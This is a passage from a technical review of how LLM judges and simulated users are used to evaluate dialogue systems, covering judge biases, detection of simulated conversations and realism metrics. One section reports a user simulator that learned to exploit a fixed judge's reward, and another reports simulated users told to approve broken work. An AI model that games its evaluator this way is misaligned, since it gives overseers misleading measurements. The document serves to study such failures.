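| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 71.0% (kappa 0.549), the best result in the study. Both gains are statistically significant. Llama's gain of 4.5 points is less certain because it loses significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

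Despite these gains, some biases grew. With the combined method, Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a preference for longer ones (+0.14). Four of the five judges shifted towards longer answers compared with the plain prompt. Asking only for reasoning worked better against style bias, lowering Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

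Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt. Recording a tie whenever the two orders disagreed raised this to 16%. On LLMBar a tie is never right, so the same rule discards correct verdicts. Simply showing both orders lowered every judge's accuracy there, by up to 11 points. Claude's gain on MT-Bench must have another cause, because it called many ties at first and fewer afterwards.

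The ties also suggest that Soumik's figure of at most 0.04 understates position bias. Soumik measured it with pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily notice that nothing differs. On MT-Bench, where the answers differ, judging each pair in both orders raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83 in about 400 comparisons, mostly because its two verdicts disagreed.

If two versions of a dialogue simulator are nearly equal, a tie is often the correct verdict, and showing the judge each pair of conversations in both orders helps to find it. If one conversation contains a serious error, the developer should read the pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order instead of counting them as ties.

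### Judges that approve too much

Leniency bias is a tendency to give higher scores than people do, or to approve things they would reject. For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of human-rejected items that the judge accepts.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a study of simulated website visitors. A model played a customer of a bank or clothes shop, such as a retiree looking for a credit card. It recorded the customer's thoughts and feelings at each step, then recommended improvements to the site. GPT-5.4 judged whether each recommendation would make a real difference to that customer. Three people with experience in software companies judged 43 of the recommendations.

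The judge had a false positive rate of 0.43 and a kappa of 0.40 with the majority of the three people. The researchers then added a line telling it to "BE VERY HARSH" and to say no unless three human annotators would all say yes. Kappa rose to 0.48, a change of only about two verdicts out of 43. The new standard was also stricter than the one for the human labels, which needed only two votes out of three. A harsher judge may therefore reject useful recommendations too, and kappa alone doesn't show how many.

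A lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are good. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes this point to Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges. Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. It also suggests having separate judges score separate criteria, so that good grammar or a tidy layout doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

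Language-model judges are often, but not always, lenient when they rate dialogue. All four judges of the Japanese counselling sessions rated overall quality more than a point higher than the experts did, while the judges in *CPM-MultiAgent* were stricter than experts on every criterion. Telling the second group to be harsh would have moved their ratings further from the experts', so developers need some human ratings before they decide whether to make a judge stricter or more lenient.

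### Which biases cancel in a comparison?

If a judge gives every conversation one point too many, the difference between two systems stays the same. Leniency therefore often matters less for ranking systems than for deciding whether a system is good enough. Chowdhury and colleagues show this by repeating their evaluation with GPT-5.5, which agreed better with people (a kappa of 0.591) but approved more recommendations:

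| Basis of the recommendations | Useful according to GPT-5.4 | Useful according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated visit with screenshots | 44.7% | 63.9% |
| Simulated visit using only the page's code | 23.8% | 39.5% |
| Code of the homepage, without a visit | 14.1% | 26.9% |

Both judges rank the three methods in the same order, with a similar gap between the first two (21 and 24 percentage points). But if a company required half of the recommendations to be useful, the best method would fail with one judge and pass with the other.

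A judge's leniency cancels out when you compare systems only if it is about equal for all of them. In the counselling study it wasn't, since the judges overrated some counsellors more than others. A very lenient judge can also give two systems nearly full marks, and then you can't tell from their scores which is better.

Position bias stops favouring either system if each comes first equally often. DeShong and colleagues avoided it by having the judge score each reply in its own prompt, but scores given this way can be too lenient. If one system always comes first, the bias stays in the result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the judges always saw the reference answer first, and the paper warns that any preference for a position would shift the win rates. The ranking of the systems might stay the same, since the bias would have helped or hurt them all equally.

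Even with a balanced order, position bias makes differences look smaller. Suppose the order decides a share *s* of the verdicts, and a system would win a share *w* of the comparisons with an unbiased judge. Its measured win rate is then:

measured win rate = s/2 + (1 − s)w

When *s* is 38%, the minimum for Qwen 3 8B, a system that should win 80% of the time appears to win only 69%. When *s* is 80%, as it is for the two small judges on CANDOR, the same system appears to win 56%. The better system still wins more often on average, but confirming that takes many more conversations.

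A judge's length and style biases don't cancel out when the systems being compared differ in length or style, and a preference for text like its own wouldn't either if one system's text were more like the judge's. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any conversation in which the assistant uses bullet points. If one assistant uses them in 80% of its conversations and the other in 10%, the first gets an average advantage of 0.35 points unrelated to quality. Judging more conversations would make this advantage look more certain without shrinking it.

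Soumik recommends giving all texts the same formatting before judging them. This is easy for a transcript, and it makes sense for a voice assistant, whose callers never see bullet points. Length is harder to equalise, because cutting a conversation removes part of what the judge has to rate. Developers can limit the comparison to conversations of similar length, but if one assistant is worse because it drags conversations out, this will hide that fault.

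## Can a judge tell simulated from real conversations, and does it favour text like its own?

Language-model judges do poorly at telling simulated conversations from real ones, unless their instructions describe how real users write. Some judges, but not all, also overrate text from their own model family. Nearly all the evidence on this second point comes from assistants' answers, not from simulated users.

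### When models write both sides

In a fully simulated dialogue, the user simulator, the assistant and the judge may come from the same company, be trained on much the same text, or even be the same model. Gandhi and colleagues used one small model as both simulator and judge. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B as both the assistant in their simulated chats and a judge of them.

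Chat models learn to behave like assistants and keep some of that manner when they play users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that cooperate until the task is done, whereas real users often get confused, lose trust and leave. A real customer might write, "jacket zip broke, can i send it back", while a simulator is more likely to write, "Hello! I'd like to return a jacket I bought last week, as the zip has unfortunately broken." A judge with the same training might have written the second message itself, so it may not recognise the message as simulated.

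### The signal that a prompted judge missed

Meshi and colleagues used the ConvApparel shopping conversations to test whether simulated conversations can be told from real ones. They combined the 4,146 real conversations with 3,549 from three simulators. The first simulator had only a prompt, the second also received three similar real conversations as examples at each turn, and the third had been fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages. The simulators and the judge were all Gemini models.

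With only a prompt, the judge labelled 57% of conversations correctly. Answering "human" every time would have given about 54%. After fine-tuning on labelled conversations, the same model reached 99%. A much simpler classifier, which used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, reached 92%, so the simulated conversations differed from the real ones in word choice, which the prompted judge failed to detect.

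The same model succeeded after fine-tuning, so it was evidently able to use the signal. Before fine-tuning, it probably didn't know how these particular shoppers write. It may also have labelled nearly every conversation human, in which case the 57% would understate its ability to rank conversations by how human they seem.

Despite its 99%, the trained classifier can miss conversations from simulators it wasn't trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained one only on real conversations and those of the prompted simulator, it caught just 4.1% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations. Training on the fine-tuned simulator instead caught 96.4% of the prompted simulator's conversations. Prompted simulators seem to have both obvious and subtle faults, and a classifier that has learned only the obvious ones misses conversations from a better simulator.

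A simulator can be useful even if a judge can tell its conversations from real ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, built simulated users who become more hostile in five planned stages, to test how chatbots balance empathy with moral guidance. They wanted a controlled stress test rather than a faithful copy of real users. A judge can assess how a chatbot handles such a user without finding the user convincing. But if the judge is rating realism, failing to tell real conversations from simulated ones undermines its scores.

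### Why other judges looked better

Jeong and colleagues report a more favourable result. They took 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI assistants, and hid the last user message in each. GPT-5 wrote a prediction of the hidden message. GPT-5 Mini then scored the real and generated messages separately, from 1 to 5, for brevity, informality and how gradually the writer gave out information. Two pairs had generation errors, which left 998.

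The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, the same in 24.9% and lower in 11.8%. But the judge only had to measure three known differences between people and simulators, which were listed in its rubric. It never had to decide which message was real. A real person who writes long, careful messages would therefore get a low score.

A simulator can also score well on this rubric by being unnaturally terse. Jeong and colleagues changed a simulator's internal activity to push it towards the role of a user. As they pushed harder, its average score rose from 1.92 to 3.65, but the share of each message that repeated the task description's wording in the same order also rose, from about 30% to 71%.

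Gul and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, with the same general aim, and asked it to pick the real one. The prompt contained three solved examples. The researchers tried ten sets of examples, and the best set gave 71% accuracy. That figure is probably somewhat high, because they chose that set by its results on conversations drawn from only 50 task descriptions.

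| Study | What the judge saw | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meshi and colleagues | One conversation | Label it human or simulated | 57% correct (about 54% for always saying "human") |
| Gul and colleagues | Two conversations, one of them real | Pick the real one | 71% correct (50% for guessing) |
| Jeong and colleagues | One message in each prompt | Score three features of style | Real message higher in 63.2% of pairs, lower in 11.8% |

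Picking the real conversation from a pair is easier than labelling one on its own, and a standard model from psychology shows by how much. Suppose each conversation gives the judge an impression of how human it is. Real and simulated conversations produce impressions that follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. If the judge has no leaning towards either answer, its accuracy is:

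one conversation at a time: Φ(d / 2)

two conversations side by side: Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An accuracy of 71% on pairs corresponds to about 65% on single conversations, and 57% on single conversations corresponds to about 60% on pairs. The format therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the two studies. The solved examples and the different judges and simulators may account for some of the rest.

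All three judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better. These tests also need to hide clues that don't come from the user. Gul and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the user's messages alone, because the assistants in the real chats wrote in a different style, which made the simulated conversations perfectly easy to spot. A judge that reads both sides could pass a test of user realism by recognising the assistant.

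### When a simulator trains against the judge

Gul and colleagues also used the judge to train a simulator, which shows how useful its 71% accuracy was. They rewarded the simulator for covering its task and, in most versions, for sounding natural. The versions differed in what assessed naturalness. After training, they ran three detectors on the simulated conversations: two classifiers they had trained themselves and Pangram, a general detector of AI-written text.

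| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that fooled at least one detector | Text that Pangram labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Judge's choice between real and simulated | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Classifier trained once | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 59.2% |

Training with either of the judge's rewards made the simulator less convincing than training with no reward for naturalness. These simulators ended up writing up to 400 words per turn. The classifier trained only once did just as badly, so the problem isn't specific to language-model judges. A simulator can learn to exploit any evaluator that stays the same while the simulator changes.

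The retrained classifier succeeded partly because two of the three detectors used in the test were the same kind of model. Pangram, the third detector, was a different kind, but it gave the same ranking at the top.

Gul and colleagues urge researchers to limit the use of LLM judges for assessing naturalness. This recommendation goes further than their evidence, which comes from a judge with 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues got better results with a judge about 44 times as large, but they also took steps to stop the simulator from exploiting the judge, so size may not be the main reason for the improvement.

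### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text more favourably than the text deserves. Family preference is the same tendency towards text from related models. Higher scores for its own text don't prove that a judge is biased, because the text may be better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple score differences can mix up the two. A judge may also be lenient towards all text.

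Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with both problems by counting only mistakes in a model's favour. They look at criteria that an answer fails and check how often the judge wrongly passes it:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

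If a judge passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of other models' failed outputs, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models, including itself, has a ratio of 1.

The researchers tested 12 judges on three sets of tasks. For programming problems and for simple instructions such as avoiding commas, a program could check whether the answer met each criterion. For medical chats, which had more subjective criteria, they used the majority verdict of five LLM judges instead.

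On programming, eight of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own answers. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but 97% of its verdicts were accurate, so the ratio compares two small numbers of errors. On simple instructions, only two judges showed a clear preference. On the medical chats, six clearly favoured their own answers, with GPT-5 highest at 1.54, and four clearly judged their own answers more harshly. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71.

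Self-preference can therefore differ in direction as well as size, and a judge's ratio on one task doesn't predict its ratio on another. On the medical chats, GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy, which is a concern for simulated dialogue because its rubrics often cover tone and empathy. On the simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger when the judge compared two answers side by side than when it rated them separately.

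DeShong and colleagues found no bias in judges towards text like their own in a study of dental-hygiene coaching. They compared coaching models from the Granite and Qwen families and checked whether a judge favoured its own family more than a control judge did. They also checked whether judges preferred models trained on text from the judge's family. No judge met their criterion for either bias, but the study used only 200 test scenarios, so it could have missed a small one. Both coaching models had also learned from replies written by Claude Sonnet 5, which may have removed much of each family's usual style.

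None of these studies measured whether a judge finds simulated users from its own family more realistic. The same method would work, as this invented example shows:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Judge from family B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Both judges prefer simulator A, possibly because it is better. The 0.4 difference between their gaps suggests family preference but doesn't show which judge is biased. Judge A could be overrating simulator A by 0.4, judge B could be overrating simulator B by 0.4, or each could be overrating its own family's simulator by 0.2. Human ratings of the two simulators would show which explanation is right.

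In Jeong and colleagues' results, GPT-5 Mini mostly gave lower scores to messages written by GPT-5, a model from the same family, than to real ones. This is slightly encouraging, since any preference for text from its own family was too weak to outweigh a rubric that rewarded short, casual messages.

### Familiar text or a recognised author?

One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model:

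perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Text has low perplexity when a model assigns high probability to most of its words. DeShong and colleagues cite earlier work that links self-preference to low perplexity. A simulator's polished request is probably more predictable to a judge than a real customer's half-finished sentence, even if the simulator comes from another company. If low perplexity is the cause, choosing a judge from a different model family would only partly reduce the bias.

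Perplexity seems to explain only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) compared perplexity with the preferences of M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging, on pairs of answers in different languages. Differences in perplexity had a correlation of between −0.3 and −0.4 with the judge's preferences, and so accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in them. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese.

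The other main explanation for self-preference is that a judge recognises its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested this in two experiments. In the first, judges evaluated selections made by themselves and by other models, with no differences in writing style that could reveal the author. Their self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. In the second, adding labels that named an author changed the scores given to identical text.

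The paper concludes that familiarity alone can't explain the judge's preference, and the effect of the labels supports this. The first experiment is weaker evidence, because removing differences in style also removes much of what could make a text familiar. Both explanations may be partly right. Developers can easily remove model names from a transcript before judging it, but removing the simulator's style would mean rewriting the conversation.

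### Was it the judge or the simulated user?

When a simulated conversation gets an undeservedly high score, the judge may have been too lenient or the simulated user too easy to help. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, can separate these causes because it uses a program instead of a judge to check whether the agent made the right changes to a database, such as cancelling the correct order. If the success rate changes when only the simulated user changes, the judge can't be the cause.

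In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and had four models play the customer in 115 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and in 75.9% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude model may be a more capable customer, but it may also have seen the tasks during training.

Results differed when Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of the first gap is expected, because an agent can fail five times at a task it sometimes completes. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular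 English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 participants, 31 simulators and all 165 shopping and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators raised its success rate, and they tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Four models specially trained to imitate users or people lowered the success rate, probably because they struggled to follow the task instructions.

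The database check is also an imperfect measure of success. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The comparison therefore shows how simulators change the benchmark's result, which is not quite the same as how well the agent served its customers.

Zhou and colleagues measured the judge's error by comparing participants' survey answers after talking to the agent with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points, or 55% of the scale, and how willing people would be to use the agent again by 0.83 points. It underestimated task success by 0.15 points. Other models showed similar patterns. Some of this error might arise because the judge didn't take part in the conversations, rather than because it is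 a language model, since human readers of the ConvApparel conversations also misjudged how satisfied the shoppers were.

An ordinary evaluation with a simulated user and an LLM judge can contain both errors. If a judge has scored both real and simulated conversations, and the real users have given their own ratings, the total error splits into two parts:

total error = (judge's score for simulated − judge's score for real) + (judge's score for real − people's ratings of real)

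Suppose real users rate an assistant at 3.6, while the judge rates their conversations at 4.1 and the simulated ones at 4.4. The total error is 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from replacing real users with simulated ones and 0.5 from the judge.

This split assumes that the judge overrates real and simulated conversations by the same amount. If it gives the simulated ones higher scores because their style is familiar, some of the 0.3 is the judge's error. To find out how much, people also need to rate the simulated conversations. If they gave those 3.6 as well, the simulated user would have made no difference to their ratings, and the whole 0.8 would be the judge's error.

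## How can real conversations serve as a common reference for generated ones?

A realism score usually depends on the judge's own idea of a realistic conversation. A set of real conversations gives every simulator the same target instead. Researchers measure the same features in the real and generated conversations, and the simulator whose conversations differ least from the real ones is the most realistic in those respects.

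This can reverse a ranking. In the study of meetings and debates by Kamoi and colleagues, o4-mini gave these average consistency scores, out of 10, to the real continuations and to ones that models generated one turn at a time:

| Who wrote the continuation | Consistency | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1, told to imitate human faults | 1.3 | 3.9 |
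| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on real conversations | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Claude Opus 4 is the furthest from the real speakers, although it would rank first, and the real speakers fourth, if a higher score counted as better. GPT-4.1 had instructions to include faults such as repetition and interruption as often as the earlier conversation did, but it overdid them.

The top score may be the wrong target for a simulator, even on a scale designed to measure likeness to people. Jeong and colleagues found that real chat messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 for brevity, informality and gradual disclosure, so a simulator that averaged 5 would be overdoing all three.

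The judge in the *VISTA* (2026) simulation toolkit scores realism without seeing any real conversation. It checks whether each message fits the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulator's prompt. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of these measures on simulated users instructed to approve broken work. Even the best measure almost always scored these users higher than normal simulated users, perhaps because a user who accepts everything rarely contradicts the profile. Comparing the simulated users' actions with those of real users, such as how often they reported a bug, perfectly separated the users told to approve broken work from the normal ones.

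Real conversations are a useful reference only if they are comparable to the generated ones. In ToolTurns, a judge gave simulated users 0.851 for quality and real users 0.772. Gholami and colleagues don't conclude that the simulated users were more human, because many of the real conversations were shorter and the rubric gave higher scores for sustained follow-up. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length, the scores differed by at most 0.03.

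### What the person really said next

To make conversations comparable, an evaluator can stop a real one just before the user speaks, have the simulator write the next message, and compare it with the one the user wrote. Both messages respond to the same history, so a difference between them can't come from the topic or the assistant.

A real person's reply is only one of many that would have been equally human. Suppose an assistant offers a customer a refund or a replacement for a broken jacket, and 60% of real customers would choose the refund. A perfect simulator would also choose the refund 60% of the time, so it would match the real customer in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A simulator that always chose the refund would match in 60%. Scoring by exact matches therefore favours the simulator that never chooses the replacement, even though 40% of real customers would.

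Comparing less specific features reduces this problem. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares a generated student's reply with the real student's by type of move (such as asking or answering), correctness, the specific error in a wrong answer, and wording. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths labelled some of the same turns to check the automatic measures. If a tutoring system is meant to correct mistakes, a simulated student who makes the same mistake as the real one is still useful, even if the wording differs.

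*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tells its judge to compare how the simulated and real users behave and to ignore what they talk about. A simulated user can lose points for writing polished messages where the real user was terse, or for putting several of the real user's follow-ups into one message.

Researchers can also compare the effects of real and simulated messages, such as which passages they retrieve. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the simulated user's queries almost never retrieved the same passages as the real user's, with an overlap of 0.01 among the top five results. Some of this difference may be harmless, because people can search for the same thing in different ways. Such variation is less likely to explain why the simulator averaged 37.5 words per message and real users averaged 12.8.

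### Keeping a simulated conversation on the real path

Whole conversations are also hard to compare because the simulated one can diverge from the real one. If the simulated customer asks for a replacement and the real one asked for a refund, the real customer's next message may make no sense as a reference. Zhou and colleagues point out that a recorded session can determine the user's goal and requirements, but not the right reply when the assistant does something new.

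*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) steers the assistant to keep generated conversations close to real ones. It uses 795 real conversations from four collections. A language model describes the user's aim, tone and persona in each one, and the simulator plays that user. The assistant model receives the original conversation and keeps its replies close to it. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, fewer than 1% of the conversations had drifted from the original. But this method can't show how the simulated user would react to a different assistant.

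A judge then rates how similar the simulated user is to the real one, from 0 to 1. In a separate test, it sees both conversations without labels and picks the one whose user sounds more human. These results are for Claude 4 Sonnet as the simulator on ClariQ, a collection of information-seeking conversations:

| What the simulator knew about the user | Similarity to the real user | Picked as more human |
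|---|---|---|
| Full description | 0.213 | 62.0% |
| Topic in three to eight words | 0.189 | 83.8% |
| Nothing | 0.010 | 0% |

When the simulated user was given only a topic, it was less like the particular person but sounded more human to the judge. We would expect this if many different messages can sound human. It could also reflect a preference for familiar text, because the judge and the simulated user were both Claude 4 Sonnet. The judge picked simulated users over real people most of the time, so a developer who tried to maximise that percentage would move further from the real conversations used as the reference.

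Hathidara and colleagues add two controls. The judge compares a real conversation with itself in the human-human control and a simulated one with itself in the proxy-proxy control. Both similarity scores should be close to 1. If a judge scores two identical real conversations at only 0.9, 0.9 is the practical maximum. If it scores identical simulated conversations lower than identical real ones, its score partly reflects how human the text sounds rather than how similar the two users are.

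The controls are much less informative when the judge chooses between two conversations. If the two are identical and in random order, the result should be about 50% whatever the judge's biases are, so rescaling scores between the two controls would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Comparing a conversation with itself also doesn't show how much two real people with the same goal differ. A simulated user can score well below a similarity of 1 and still be as close to the real user as another person would be.

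### From real conversations to a realism profile

The other main method compares how often simulated and real users complain, disclose things or stop talking across whole sets of conversations, without requiring any one simulated user to match a particular person. In the refund example, the perfect simulator gets a perfect result under this method, and the one that always asks for a refund is clearly wrong.

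Liu and colleagues built realsim, released in May 2026, on this principle. They selected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M. In each conversation, the user spent at least four turns on one task. The conversations cover 16 domains, including mental health, cybersecurity, job applications and song or poem writing.

GPT-4o-mini summarised each user's goal, such as planning a trip to New York, in fewer than 20 words. Each simulator then had a conversation with the same goal, so the real and simulated sets contained the same mix of tasks. The assistant was always GPT-4o-mini without special instructions.

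The researchers compared the two sets on eight dimensions:

- what users ask for (intent)
- how they respond to the chatbot's answers (feedback)
- the emotions they express
- the personal information they reveal (identity)
- what they seem to know
- how much they write
- how readable and varied their language is
- how many language errors they make

For categories such as feedback, realsim uses total variation distance. If *p* is the share of real turns in a category and *q* is the share of simulated turns, then:

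total variation distance = ½ × sum of |p − q| over all categories

An invented example shows how it works:

| Feedback | Real users | Simulated users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Negative | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Positive | 8% | 35% | 27 points |

The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences, (0.20 + 0.07 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.27, so 27% of the simulated turns would need a different label for the distributions to match. The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no category in common. It doesn't show which categories differ, so a developer still needs the table, which shows that these simulated users give too much praise.

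For numbers such as word counts, realsim uses Wasserstein distance. For two sets of equal size, we calculate it by sorting each set, pairing the values in order and averaging the gaps. Suppose three real users write 50, 100 and 300 words, and three simulated users write 140, 150 and 160. Both groups average 150 words, but the gaps are 90, 50 and 140, so the distance is about 93. The simulator matches the average but doesn't produce any terse or talkative users.

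### What realsim found

Liu and colleagues tested seven simulators. One was UserLM, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation and introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). The other six were three general models, each tested with two kinds of persona. The generic persona was just a human user, while the informed one fitted the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The feedback and identity columns show total variation distance multiplied by 100.

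| User | Words per conversation | Distance in words | Distance in feedback | Distance in identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 60.4 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 208.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 287.5 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 267.8 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 373.3 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 509.6 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
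| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 1,951.3 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The six prompted simulators wrote two to 14 times as much as real users, even though their prompts mentioned that people make typos, tend to be lazy about typing and spread information over several turns. The simulators also gave more positive feedback, expressed more joy and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Informed personas increased this excess disclosure for all three models, presumably because a simulator given an age and an illness tends to mention them.

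These differences can change what an evaluation tests. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini, simulating a user, often asked how to improve a résumé. A chatbot could give excellent advice about résumés and still write poor ones, and an evaluation using this simulator would largely miss the problem.

Matching an average can hide a difference here too. Real users and GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona both averaged 7.01 turns, but the Wasserstein distance between them was 0.91 turns. Some scores use only averages and can't detect this. The human alignment score in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) is an example:

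score = 1 − average of |simulated value / human value − 1|

The score is an average over several text statistics, and a perfect match scores 1. On realsim's word counts alone, UserLM would score 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona would score −0.79. The formula also penalizes simulators more for writing too much than for writing too little. A simulator that wrote one word per conversation would score about 0.01, far better than GPT-4o-mini.

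Other features show when users reveal information as well as how much. Gul and colleagues recorded which part of the task came up at each turn. In conversations of up to six turns, real users revealed 56% of the task in their first message, and prompted models revealed much more. Real users needed 34 words for each part of the task, 40% fewer than any simulator. Some real customers explain everything at once, so a judge that reads one conversation at a time might not object when a simulated customer does, even though it is a fault if nearly all simulated customers do.

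A simulator can also have the right overall distribution but vary too little between situations. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when looking for music recommendations. UserLM had the smallest distances for most dimensions, but it didn't reproduce this pattern.

### How much do two groups of real people differ?

A distance of 0.27 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two groups of real people would be, since even random samples from the same population differ somewhat. Meshi and colleagues measured this variation in ConvApparel by comparing 300 real shopping conversations with 300 other real ones.

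The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For conversation length, it is the largest difference, at any turn, between the shares of conversations in each set that have ended by then. A value of 0.791 means that at some turn the two shares differ by about 79 percentage points.

| Feature | People and other people | People and prompted simulator | People and simulator with real examples | People and fine-tuned simulator |
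|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 |
| Words from the user | 0.045 | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.260 |

The prompted simulator's error in conversation length was about 24 times the difference between the two human groups, so chance can't explain it. On greetings and thanks, the simulator was as close to people as the two human groups were to each other. Without the first column, a developer might have spent time correcting that second difference, which was only noise.

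This baseline may somewhat understate how much people vary. Participants averaged more than four conversations each, so the same person could appear in both groups. Shoppers in another country or on another website would probably differ more.

### Reactions to a bad assistant

A simulator may copy how people talk to one assistant without having learned how they respond to problems. Meshi and colleagues tested this with their deliberately bad recommender. They gave two simulators conversations with only the good recommender, as training data for one and as prompt examples for the other, and then had both talk to the bad one. They compared the simulators with real shoppers who had used the bad recommender. Those shoppers reported more frustration than users of the good one (0.16 compared with 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 compared with 0.38).

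Like the real shoppers, both simulators became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. For accepting recommendations, the fine-tuned simulator's distance from people was 0.015, compared with 0.201 for the prompt-only simulator. For the number of turns, the distances were 0.436 and 0.872, so even the fine-tuned simulator was far from realistic.

The simulator fine-tuned without the bad recommender's conversations was closer to people on eight of the 11 features than the version fine-tuned on the full dataset, which includes them. Extra relevant data shouldn't normally make a simulator worse. The difference may come from chance variation between training runs, in which case some of the smaller advantages in these comparisons could also be chance. The test also covers only one type of bad assistant, and people may react differently to one that is slow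 or rude.

Zhou and colleagues measure a similar reaction without building a second assistant. Among user replies that are clearly positive or negative, they calculate how much more often a negative reply follows an error than a turn without one:

Δ = share of negative replies after an error − share of negative replies otherwise

Suppose errors occur in 25% of the assistant's turns. Real users reply negatively to half of these turns and to 10% of the rest, or 20% of all turns. A simulator that replies negatively at random 20% of the time has the same distribution of feedback, so the total variation distance between the simulator and the real users is 0. But Δ is 0.4 for the real users and 0 for the simulator.

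The researchers convert this difference to a score of 100 × (1 − |difference| / 2), which gives 80 in the example. That score looks good even though the simulator doesn't react to errors at all, so the two values of Δ are more informative than the score alone.

### Judge ratings beside resemblance to real therapy

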